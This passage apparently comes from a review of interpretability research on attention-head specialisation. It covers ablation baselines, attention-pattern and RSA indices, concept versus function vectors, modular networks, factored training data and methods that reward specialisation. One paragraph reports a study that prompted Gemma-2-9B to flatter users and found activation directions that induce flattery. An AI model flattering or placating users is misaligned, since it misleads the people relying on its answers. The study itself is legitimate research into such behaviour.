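The method failed in OLMoE, where its clusters on natural text bore no relation to the heads' attention patterns (adjusted Rand index 0.006). Xu suspected that heads coordinate differently depending on which experts are active, and so divided the texts into four sets by their routing. In one set of 637 texts, the index rose to 0.191. When the texts were divided at random ten times, the best index averaged 0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the result was about three standard deviations above the random baseline. But removing a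 group of 22 heads found this way lowered the loss, and lowered it most on texts that had not been used to find the group.

However, the baseline and the ablation tested different things. The index measures how well the clusters as a whole match heads labelled by attention pattern, but only 2 of the 22 removed heads had a label. Removing these heads also did not noticeably improve OLMoE's accuracy, which fell by 1.7 percentage points on the 637 texts and rose by 1.2 on the rest. A loss of 7.65 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,000 for the right token. A model that is so often confidently wrong can lower its loss just by becoming less confident. The group is probably unnecessary on this test rather than harmful.

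### Controls, layers and labels

The z-score of 36 for OLMo does not mean that this group matters most. Removing the five-head group from the same model raised the loss by more, but z was only 1.83, because the effects of the random sets had a standard deviation of 0.69 nats on random text, compared with 0.04 on natural text. Five values also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the effects of random sets are normally distributed, z has to exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and three of the four successes fall below this threshold on the loss. Pythia on natural text easily exceeds it on accuracy, which fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.

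A second problem with the best result is that the random heads used for comparison may have come from different layers. All ten of OLMo's heads were in layers 0 and 1, but the study's general procedure draws random heads from the whole model, and it describes matching layers only for the tests on random text. A set of ten drawn from the whole model would contain about one head from those two layers. Removing heads from early layers is unusually damaging. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu removed random sets of five heads from OLMo's layer 0, and accuracy at continuing sequences such as days of the week fell by 57.5 points on average. OLMo's ten heads may therefore matter largely because they are in early layers.

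The tests on random text are weak for a different reason, because the models could hardly do the task. OLMo's accuracy was 1.0% before any removal. If the random tokens came from a range of 9,900, as in Xu's companion work, assigning them equal probability would give a loss of 9.2, slightly better than the intact model's 9.47. After the removal the loss was 11.3, worse than the loss of about 10.8 from assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary.

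Xu recommends the logit of the right token as the main indicator, but this measure can mislead. If $u_k$ is the logit of token $k$, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_k e^{u_k} - u_{\text{right}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. In Pythia on natural text, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term of the loss formula must have fallen by 2.95. This means the competing tokens shared almost all of the drop. Xu interprets the gap between the two measures as a sign that later layers partly rebuild the lost output, but the formula accounts for the gap without any rebuilding. Tan and colleagues used the difference between two logits, which does not change when both shift by the same amount.

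The clustering was partly supervised. Xu tried five numbers of clusters and kept the one that best matched the labels from attention patterns, then favoured a cluster whose labelled heads mostly shared one label. The labels may therefore explain some of the successes. Removing the same number of heads chosen by label alone would show how much the clustering adds. The clusters also depend heavily on the input. Natural and random text gave nearly unrelated clusters in the same model (adjusted Rand index of at most 0.15).

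### The same attention pattern in three models

Attention patterns are no better as a general guide to the effect of removal. Xu tested them on four tasks in the same three models by replacing the outputs of the selected heads with their averages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the "Mary and John" task. The figures in brackets are averages for ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Accuracy before any removal was 90.4% in Pythia, 87.8% in OLMo and 58.6% in OLMoE.

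| Heads selected because they attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| the token after an earlier copy (induction) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| the right name (name movers) | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| the repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

Five of the twelve removals lowered performance by more than ten points, but the effect of one of them, removing the name movers in OLMo, was within the normal range for removing random heads. No pattern identified important heads in all three models. Previous-token heads, for example, were essential in Pythia but not in the other two models.

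Some of the apparent failures come from the ablation rather than from the pattern. In Pythia, the name movers evidently contribute, but other heads can make up for their loss. Removing the name movers alone therefore makes them look useless, since the model became slightly more accurate. Removing only the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points, while removing both groups lowered it by 53 and made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

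In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points, probably by making words that are not names less likely rather than by improving the choice between names. Before the removal, OLMoE already preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, and most of its errors were words that are not names.

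In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the type of attention pattern a head showed predicted the direction of the effect of disabling it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) classified heads by attention pattern, then disabled them by replacing their attention with a uniform spread. Disabling heads that detect violations of a nesting rule made the models follow that rule less on unfamiliar inputs, while disabling heads that match signs made them follow it more.

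### Pattern and function during training

If a head were useful because of its attention pattern, the pattern and the usefulness should appear together in training. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* follows heads through saved checkpoints and reports cases where the pattern appears first and cases where the usefulness does. Xu took the heads that had a given pattern at the end of training and removed the same heads at earlier points in training.

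Many heads in these models become attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. After 2 billion tokens of training, the OLMo heads that later became sinks did not yet favour the first token. Their selectivity was 0.6 times that of uniform attention, below the threshold of 30 for labelling a head a sink. But removing them already lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. In OLMoE, selectivity rose from 30 to 187 between two later checkpoints, while the damage from removal stayed almost the same.

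The opposite happened in Pythia after about 1 billion tokens. Its future previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74, but removing them did not lower accuracy, and it improved the loss. A second cheap index, the participation ratio, was just as misleading. This is the effective number of directions in which a head's output varies:

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction $i$. It was 32 for these heads, far above its value of about 2 at the start of training.

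Xu describes the first case as function appearing before the attention pattern, but the ablation measured only next-token prediction in general. It shows that the future sinks mattered for prediction after 2 billion tokens of training, but not which function they served. They may have served a different function then and lost it later.

Heads do change function in this way. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu screened every head in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE for the induction pattern at up to ten points in training. The function appeared early, but the heads that performed it changed. Xu compared the heads that first passed the screen with those that passed it at the end. The number of heads in both sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMoE, the selectivities of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3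 and 1.

Once these heads no longer qualified as induction heads, the effect of removing them depended on what they had become. Three of Pythia's early induction heads became attention sinks. Removing them lowered accuracy on repeated random text by 10.2 points when the induction pattern first appeared, but had no effect at the end of training. One OLMoE head began attending to the earlier copy of the current token. Its induction score was then 1, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, 5.5 standard deviations worse than removing random heads from the same layer.

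The likely reason is that induction has two steps and the selectivity score detects only the second. The model first finds an earlier copy of the current token, then attends to the token that followed it. Another OLMoE head supports this explanation. It attended to earlier copies throughout training and its induction score never exceeded 1, yet removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

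These drops are large relative to the final accuracy on the test, which was only about 4–5%. Accuracy this low also makes the controls noisy, and Xu notes that a single random set can shift the result by several points. Only one model had heads that lost the induction pattern but remained necessary, and each model was trained only once, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Concept vectors and function vectors

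The low-compute measures discussed so far describe where heads attend or when they are focused. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, examines the content of their outputs instead. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared RSA with a causal method in four models: the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5.

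Their prompts illustrated seven relations between words, such as antonyms, plurals and causes, with a few solved examples. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

For RSA, they recorded a head's output vector $v_m$ on each prompt $m$ and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. They then checked whether pairs with the same relation were more similar than other pairs:

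$$\text{RSA}_h = \text{rank correlation}\big(\cos(v_m, v_n),\; D_{mn}\big)$$

Here $D_{mn}$ is 1 if prompts $m$ and $n$ illustrate the same relation and 0 otherwise. A head scores highly if its outputs for an English antonym question and a multiple-choice antonym question resemble each other more than either resembles its output for a question about plurals.

Opiełka and colleagues used activation patching as their causal method. They changed the examples in a prompt so that the word pairs no longer illustrated antonyms, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". They then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

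The two methods chose mostly different heads. Their top 20 lists shared 1 head in the smaller Llama model, 0 in the larger Llama model, 4 in the smaller Qwen model and 1 in the larger Qwen model. Their top 100 lists overlapped more than chance would predict, sharing 28, 6, 39 and 13 heads in the same four models, whereas random lists would share about 10, 2, 13 and 2. Part of this excess may come from both kinds of head lying in similar layers.

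Steering experiments suggest that the heads RSA finds have outputs that affect the model's behaviour as well as looking orderly. Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the top few heads on each list, calling the sum for the patching list a function vector and the sum for the RSA list a concept vector. They multiplied each vector by 10 or 15 and added it to the residual stream while the model read a new prompt.

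The new prompts contained three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations. When the relation was antonyms and the final word was "salty", Llama-3.1-70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, from antonym vectors taken from each format.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
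|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". A function vector therefore encodes both the relation and the prompt's format, and it works best when the two prompts have the same format. A concept vector encodes the relation in a way that transfers between formats, but when the formats matched, its effect was usually smaller than a function vector's.

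Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, whereas function vectors can make the model perform the task without any examples. This may explain why patching misses the concept heads, since spoiled examples no longer contain the relation to strengthen. Patching between formats did not find them either.

Steering at ten times the normal strength shows what a vector can do, but not whether the model relies on it, which removal tests. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed both kinds of head in 17 models while the models completed abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They also ranked heads by how closely their outputs matched the brain activity of people doing the same task. They compared the effect of each removal with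 that of removing five random sets of the same number of heads.

Removing the function-vector heads did the most harm, with a peak loss of 42.6 points beyond random removal, compared with 20.7 for the concept heads and 12.8 for the brain-like heads. Removing the concept heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models, so they matter at least on this task. RSA had identified heads that were necessary to some degree, but not the most important ones.

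For one group of heads in the same study, an appealing index was a misleading guide to the effect of removal. These heads attend mainly to the odd item out, such as the B in AAABAAA, and people look at that item too. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fit this description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. The random sets were matched only for size, so these heads may lie in layers that matter less, but the result gives no evidence that the model depends on them for this task.

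Perfectly distinct representations need not come from distinct heads either. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma-2-9B to agree with users out of warmth, to flatter them, or to avoid conflict. A simple classifier distinguished the three styles with 100% accuracy using the model's activations. Some separation was expected because different instructions produced the styles, but accuracy was still 96.7% when only the situation differed.

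Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warm style than for the other two, and none was specific to flattery or to avoiding conflict. Flattery was still the easiest style to induce, because adding eight directions to the activations of a neutral prompt reproduced 98% of its effect. Removing the same eight directions while the model was flattering had less than 1% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. The eight directions were enough to induce flattery but barely needed for it, so other directions must carry the same information.

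### Communities of skills

Neuroscientists often ask whether network communities match known mental functions. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) examines this question in three versions of Llama with about 7 billion parameters each. The components it studies are whole weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one layer, rather than single heads.

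They used ChatGPT 3.5 to list the skills that questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets require, such as planning or working memory. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each weight matrix survived. Multiplying the two tables gives the strength of the link between skill $i$ and matrix $k$:

$$B_{ik} = \sum_j (\text{questions in dataset } j \text{ that need skill } i) \times (\text{importance of matrix } k \text{ for dataset } j)$$

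Two skills are close if they depend on the same weight matrices. When Bhandari and colleagues clustered the skills, the communities of skills did not match standard categories such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. Communities of weight matrices did differ in their mix of skills.

They then tested whether those communities are useful units. They trained only the matrices in one community on datasets that use its skills, and compared this with training an equal number of randomly chosen matrices. The community's matrices changed more than the random ones, but accuracy was no better. Training all matrices worked best.

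The mismatch with cognitive categories is hard to interpret because the formula links skills to matrices only through datasets. Two skills that always occur in the same datasets will have identical links, even if the model processes them in different places. Errors in ChatGPT's labels would also make any real match harder to detect. The training experiment is more informative because it has a random baseline, but it shows where a model can learn, not which matrices it needs for what it already does. A removal test with the same communities would show that.

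### When a cheap index is a fair first screen

The most successful low-compute measure in these studies, attribution patching, estimates the causal effect itself. It uses gradients to predict what would happen if an experimenter replaced each head's output, so it can score all heads at once instead of running the model again for each one. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.983 between these estimates and the measured effects of patching, and the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads. Similarity to brain activity had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with patching effects. However, because attribution patching approximates patching, it has the same limitations and would probably also miss concept heads.

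Descriptive indices are more reliable for broad classes than for single components. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to classify elliptic curves from a list of 128 numbers per curve. In theory the numbers at prime positions determine the others, and the models attended mostly to prime positions. Patching confirmed that these positions mattered. Seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were prime, although primes make up about a quarter of the list.

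Attention did not show which primes mattered. In the head where Konda compared attention with patching, position 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten most important positions. Position 31 had the largest effect and received less than 1% of the attention.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Researchers can ablate the high-scoring heads and discard the false alarms, but they will never test the heads they screened out. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that the five heads in GPT-2-large with the strongest induction pattern accounted for 3.6% of the model's copying advantage. Removing the rest of their weight-based community while leaving those five in place destroyed 102% of it, so screening by attention pattern alone would have missed the heads responsible for nearly all of the advantage.

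Testing a random sample of the rejected heads gives a rough estimate of how many important heads the screen misses. If 200 rejected heads are all dispensable, the share of important heads among the rest is probably below 1.5%. In a model with 5,120 heads, that could still be about 75 heads. The estimate leaves out backup heads, which matter only when other heads are also removed.

The ablation used as the standard must be correct. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy-to-make programming mistake, zeroing part of an attention layer's output after $W_O$ has mixed the heads. On a copying task, the resulting importance scores correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. The study also recommends testing selected heads on data not used to select them.

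An index that takes little compute is therefore a fair first screen when missing a head does little harm and every selected head is then ablated on new data, with random heads from the same layers as controls. Such a screen is often good enough for finding a few heads through which to steer a model, but not for showing that a function is confined to certain heads, because that claim depends on all the heads the screen rejected. Each new model still has to be tested, even when there is evidence from another, as the results for previous-token heads in Pythia and OLMo showed.

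## Experiments where the right answer is known

When a measure shows little specialisation in a language model, either the heads have no separate functions or the measure failed to detect them. We can't tell which from the score, because nobody knows the true list of a language model's functions. Researchers avoid this problem by designing experiments in which they know what the measure should detect. Some build a network from two parts and control how strongly the parts are connected. Others train a transformer on artificial data whose hidden structure they designed.

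### Two modules with adjustable connections

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons each. Every neuron connects to every neuron in its own module, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exist. In the main experiment, each module receives a different handwritten digit as input. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. The network can solve this task in a modular way if each module recognises its own digit and receives from the other module only whether the other digit is odd or even.

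The modularity index Q follows directly from $p$. With $n$ neurons per module, there are $2n^2$ connections inside the modules and $2pn^2$ between them, so the share inside is $1/(1+p)$. The share expected by chance is 1/2, which gives

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between the modules disappear.

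Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier to identify a digit from the activity of one module. For ablation, they trained a classifier to identify the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and recorded how much worse it did on each digit. For correlation, they tested whether a module's activity was more similar for two inputs that shared a digit than for two arbitrary inputs.

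Each method gives a strength $\mathcal{M}(m,k)$ for the link between module $m$ and digit $k$, and a baseline $b$ that means no link. The specialisation score $F$ is then

$$\bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,k) = \frac{\mathcal{M}(m,k) - b}{1-b}, \qquad F^m = \bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,1) - \bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,2), \qquad F = \frac{|F^1 - F^2|}{2}$$

Suppose a classifier names a module's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other module's digit 55% of the time, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.50, so if the other module gives the same accuracies with the digits swapped, $F$ is 0.44.

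On all three measures, specialisation was weak even in networks with a Q above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q came close to 0.5. This is because Q depends on the proportion of connections that cross between modules, while specialisation depends on how much information those connections carry. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.11, or 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. A single connection in each direction gives a Q of 0.498, so the top fifth of the Q scale covers everything from 69 connections to one. The task requires the modules to exchange one bit, and 69 connections can carry far more than that.

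The agreement between the measures is encouraging, but the measures are less independent than they seem. Béna and Goodman trained a new classifier after the network had finished learning, and the ablation blanks out a module only for that classifier. Like probing, it tests where information about a digit can be found, not which module the network's own answer depends on. A module that contains information about both digits but uses only one of them would get a low score.

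Béna and Goodman's measures can miss a real division of labour. In one version of their network, each module had its own output, and the network's answer came from whichever module produced the largest value. Often one module ended up giving most of the answers, while the other supplied it with information. The answering module had to represent both digits, so the specialisation score was low. Béna and Goodman note that this arrangement is arguably a form of specialisation too.

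### When the modules specialise

Béna and Goodman then varied the data and the size of the network to find out when specialisation appears. One condition is that the inputs are separable. The more often the two digits were equal, the less the modules specialised, because a module that recognises its own digit can then guess the other. Specialisation was stronger when they replaced the digits with letters and gave each module a different set.

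The other condition is scarcity: specialisation increased when the modules had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections mattered most, since information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised once they were too small to recognise two digits each.

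Scarcity can also reduce specialisation. In the attention models of *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, heads specialised when there were enough of them and shared tasks when there were too few. This is compatible with the earlier result, where the size of each module was limited rather than the number of modules. If a module is too small for two jobs, another module has to do one of them, but if there are fewer modules than jobs, some module has to do more than one.

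Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single input. These networks run for several time steps, and Béna and Goodman scored each step separately, which revealed changes that a single score for the whole run would average out. With a fixed image, specialisation fell as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images it kept falling, since each step brought new information worth exchanging. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other module's digit.

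### Data with independent hidden parts

The same approach works for transformers if the experimenter designs the training data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five independent random processes, called factors. At every step, each factor produces a symbol, and the combination of the five symbols determines the token. Three factors have three possible symbols and two have four, so there are $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations. The transformer receives only a token number, such as 347, without any indication that it stands for five symbols.

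To predict the next token, a model has to track how likely each factor's three hidden states are, given the earlier tokens. The three probabilities sum to one, so two dimensions per factor are enough. A model that tracks the five factors separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination of hidden states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$. Because the factors are independent, tracking them separately loses no information.

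The transformers learned to track the factors separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas tracking every combination would have required 135. The factors' subspaces were also nearly perpendicular. The factors took up 14 dimensions in total when measured one at a time and 12 when measured together. If the subspaces had been exactly perpendicular, the two numbers would have been equal. Shai and colleagues found similar results in a model whose stream had 480 dimensions, enough to track every combination.

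These models therefore have five independent functions, each with its own subspace. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studies transformers trained on data of this kind, called factored sequence processes, and finds that the attention heads need not divide along the same lines. A head may serve a single factor, several heads may combine to serve one factor, or one head may contribute to several factors. Which of these happens depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process that generates the data. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the hidden state changes from step to step.

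### How work can shift between heads

Separate functions do not require separate heads, because the rest of the model receives only the sum of a layer's heads. Let $X$ be the residual stream, with one row per position, and suppose two heads have the same attention pattern $A$ but different OV matrices, $M_1$ and $M_2$. Together they add

$$AXM_1 + AXM_2 = AX(M_1 + M_2)$$

to the stream. Adding any matrix $D$ to $M_1$ and subtracting it from $M_2$ leaves this sum unchanged. The only restriction is that a head passes everything it copies through $d_h$ numbers, so neither OV matrix can have a rank (number of independent directions) above $d_h$.

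Now suppose the layer has to update two factors, and the matrices $B_1$ and $B_2$ make the right updates in two perpendicular subspaces. Any two heads whose OV matrices add up to $B_1 + B_2$ will make both updates correctly. The table shows four such pairs and how much of each factor's update remains after head 1 is removed.

| Division of work | Head 1 | Head 2 | Factor 1 update remaining | Factor 2 update remaining |
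|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor each | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | 0% | 100% |
| Equal shares | $\tfrac{1}{2}B_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}B_2$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}B_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}B_2$ | 50% | 50% |
| One idle head | $B_1 + B_2$ | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Partly opposed heads | $2B_1 - B_2$ | $2B_2 - B_1$ | −100% | 200% |

The four layers compute exactly the same function. Ablating the heads would show a perfect double dissociation in the first layer and none in the second or third. In the fourth, removing head 1 reverses the update to factor 1 and doubles the update to factor 2. Each result is correct for the heads of that network, but we can't infer from any of them whether the two functions are independent, since they are equally independent in all four.

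Each factor occupies two dimensions, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ have rank 2 and their sum has rank 4. If $d_h = 2$ limits each head to rank 2, only the first row of the table is possible, because every other row needs a head of rank 4. This rules out redundancy here, but each head could still serve both factors by handling one dimension of each.

Work can shift even when the heads have different attention patterns. Suppose factor 1 needs pattern $A_1$ and factor 2 needs pattern $A_2$, but the heads have learned two blends, $P = 0.75A_1 + 0.25A_2$ and $R = 0.25A_1 + 0.75A_2$. The original patterns can be recovered exactly:

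$$A_1 = 1.5P - 0.5R, \qquad A_2 = 1.5R - 0.5P$$

The layer works perfectly if the head with pattern $P$ makes 1.5 times the update to factor 1 and −0.5 times the update to factor 2, and the other head does the reverse. A researcher looking at the two attention maps would see neither of the patterns the factors need.

### Effective subspace attention

*In which subspace* a head writes therefore matters as much as where it attends. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* proposes a quantity called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns with what the OV matrices write into a given subspace. It describes how much one position contributes to one factor at another position through all the heads together. In the simple case above, where head $h$ makes $g_h^f$ times the correct update to factor $f$, we can write it as

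$$E^f_{ij} = \sum_h g^f_h\, a^h_{ij}$$

For the two blended heads, the result for factor 1 is $1.5P - 0.5R$, which is $A_1$. For all four layers in the table, it is $A$ for both factors, because the multiples of each update add up to one. It depends on what the layer computes and is unaffected by how that computation is split across the heads. Unlike an ordinary attention weight, it can be negative. Calculating it requires knowing the subspaces, which is straightforward with designed data and much harder in a language model.

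Some tasks require negative values. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on a single process with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and otherwise stays put. According to their theory, the attention layer should give a token $n$ steps back an influence proportional to $\zeta^n$, where $\zeta = 1 - 3x$ is an eigenvalue of the process. If $x$ is 0.15, the values of $\zeta^n$ are 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and so on, and one head can produce this pattern by attending less to more distant tokens.

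If $x$ is above 1/3, $\zeta$ is negative. In the extreme case, $x = 0.5$, the process never stays in the same state. Evidence that it was in state 1 one step ago is therefore evidence against state 1 now, while the same evidence from two steps ago is evidence for it. The influences from one step back onwards are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this pattern, and one-head models predicted worse. Two-head models learned the predicted solution. One head attended to tokens an even number of steps back and the other to tokens an odd number of steps back, and their OV vectors pointed in opposite directions. Piotrowski and colleagues multiplied each head's attention by the length of its OV vector, subtracted one result from the other, and got the predicted alternating pattern.

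Here a single function needs two heads because of a restriction in the softmax. Someone who inspected the heads separately might report an "even" head and an "odd" head and conclude that the model had two functions.

### How heads diverge during training

The algebra shows which divisions of work are possible, but not which ones training produces. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied a model simple enough that they could derive the course of training mathematically. Each input is a short sequence in which one token contains a signal and the others are pure noise, and the attention layer has to return the token with the signal. Each head calculates its attention by comparing its single vector with each token, and the layer averages the heads' outputs with equal weight. Without OV matrices, the heads cannot exchange work in the way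 just described, so any specialisation must be in where they attend.

In the simplest version, the signal has two parts. One always points in the same direction, and the other points in a second direction with a random sign. At first, all heads align with the constant part and stay alike. They separate later, some aligning with the positive version of the second part and others with the negative. In a simulation with 10,000-dimensional tokens, the heads began to separate after about ten times as much training as they needed to start learning the constant part.

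The delay arises because identical heads receive identical updates. They can separate only if the small random differences between their starting weights grow, and this takes time. In $D$ dimensions, the heads need a number of examples proportional to $D$ to learn the average signal, but about $D \log D$ to begin to specialise. When the signal varies in several directions, the heads separate along one direction at a time, starting with the one in which it varies most. A researcher who measured too early in training would find no specialisation, even in heads that would specialise later.

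With three hidden directions and eight heads, the heads learned the eight combinations of positive and negative signs, so every head responded to all three directions. Sagitova and colleagues also tried a modified softmax, which divides by the total over all heads, so that a head with low scores contributes little. With this change, each head tended to align with a single direction. A specialisation index that compares heads with the hidden directions would therefore be much higher for the second model, even though the data were the same and only a detail of the architecture had changed.

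Redundant heads are harmful in this model because a softmax head cannot switch off when it has detected nothing. Suppose a layer with two heads processes five tokens, and one head attends only to the right token while the other spreads its attention evenly. Averaging the two heads gives the right token a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. The error, the sum of squared differences from the correct weights, is $0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.20$. It would be zero if the second head could switch off.

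In an ordinary transformer, the OV matrix can shrink a useless head's output, but only by the same factor on every input, so it cannot suppress a head only when that head has nothing to contribute. Sagitova and colleagues point out that redundant heads become harmless in related models of in-context regression. Whether surplus heads are harmful therefore depends on the task and on how the layer combines its heads, and researchers cannot determine this just from how easily they can prune heads from real models.

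### Rewarding clustered weights or selective use

Training can reward modules for specialising if they do not reliably do so by themselves. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, compared two kinds of reward in image classifiers with 100 classes. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules, so the boundaries were known in advance but the function of each module was not. One reward, taken from earlier work, encourages strong weights within modules and weak weights between them, which increases the structural modularity that studies of ordinary networks only measured.

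Their own method, sparse competition, rewards selective use and leaves the weights free. For each image, only the most active module in the layer passes on its output. Let $q(x)$ be the softmax of the four modules' activity levels on image $x$, and $H$ the entropy. The method adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \text{mean}_x\, H\big(q(x)\big) - H\big(\text{mean}_x\, q(x)\big)$$

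The first part is low when one module clearly dominates on each image. The second prevents the network from using the same module for every image. Neither part uses the class labels.

Rossigneux and Haroun scored specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. The score is zero if the two are independent, and at most $\log 4$ (about 1.39 nats) with four modules. Sparse competition scored 0.649, clustered weights 0.049 and ordinary training 0.036. Accuracy was between 57.7% and 58.8% for all three. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

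This is a large difference, but sparse competition rewards something close to what the score measures. The extra loss term trains the network to use different modules for different images, and images of the same class look alike, so they tend to get the same module. Removing modules is a more independent test. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, removed one module at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that module's classes with the loss on all the others. The table gives the results for two of the layers, in percentage points.

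| Training | Layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse competition | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Clustered weights | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Sparse competition | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Clustered weights | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |

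The ordinary network is a null baseline. Its "modules" are arbitrary blocks of neurons, but removing the block that is most active for a class still hurts that class most. In the second layer, sparse competition barely exceeds this baseline, while clustered weights reach twice its value. In the third layer, sparse competition scores highest. The results for clustered weights are hard to interpret because most classes are assigned to a few modules, and in the third layer the effective number of modules with any class is only 1.71 out of four. Sparse competition spreads the classes evenly and has thirteen times the mutual information of clustered weights, but removing its modules shows no comparable advantage.

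A control experiment shows that modules can become selective without becoming independent. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same extra loss term but let all four modules pass on their output during training. Which module was most active again revealed a lot about the class. But accuracy fell when they then let only that module pass on its output, because the network had learned to rely on the others too.

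### How far the results carry over to large models

Some of these results apply directly to large models. One counterexample is enough to show that high structural modularity does not guarantee specialisation. The algebra showing that work can shift between heads also holds for any layer that adds up its heads' outputs. However, small experiments cannot show how often these effects occur in large models. A Q of 0.4 was too low for specialisation in two modules of 25 neurons on one task, but this does not give a threshold for other networks. It is also unclear whether a large model's heads are scarce relative to the functions they serve, because it has thousands of heads but also many more functions than a small network.

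Designed data is also simpler than language, whose hidden parts are unknown and surely not independent. Shai and colleagues tested mild dependence by replacing some tokens with random ones, which makes the correct beliefs about the factors depend on each other. The models still began by tracking the factors separately in about ten dimensions, even though this lost information. If there was enough noise, they later used more dimensions. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models behave similarly, but they tested only small transformers.

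The best evidence that heads share work in real language models comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They divided the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into many simple parts, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. One head in layer 1 has the attention pattern of a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But this behaviour depended on one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights, both spread over several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query parts had hardly any effect.

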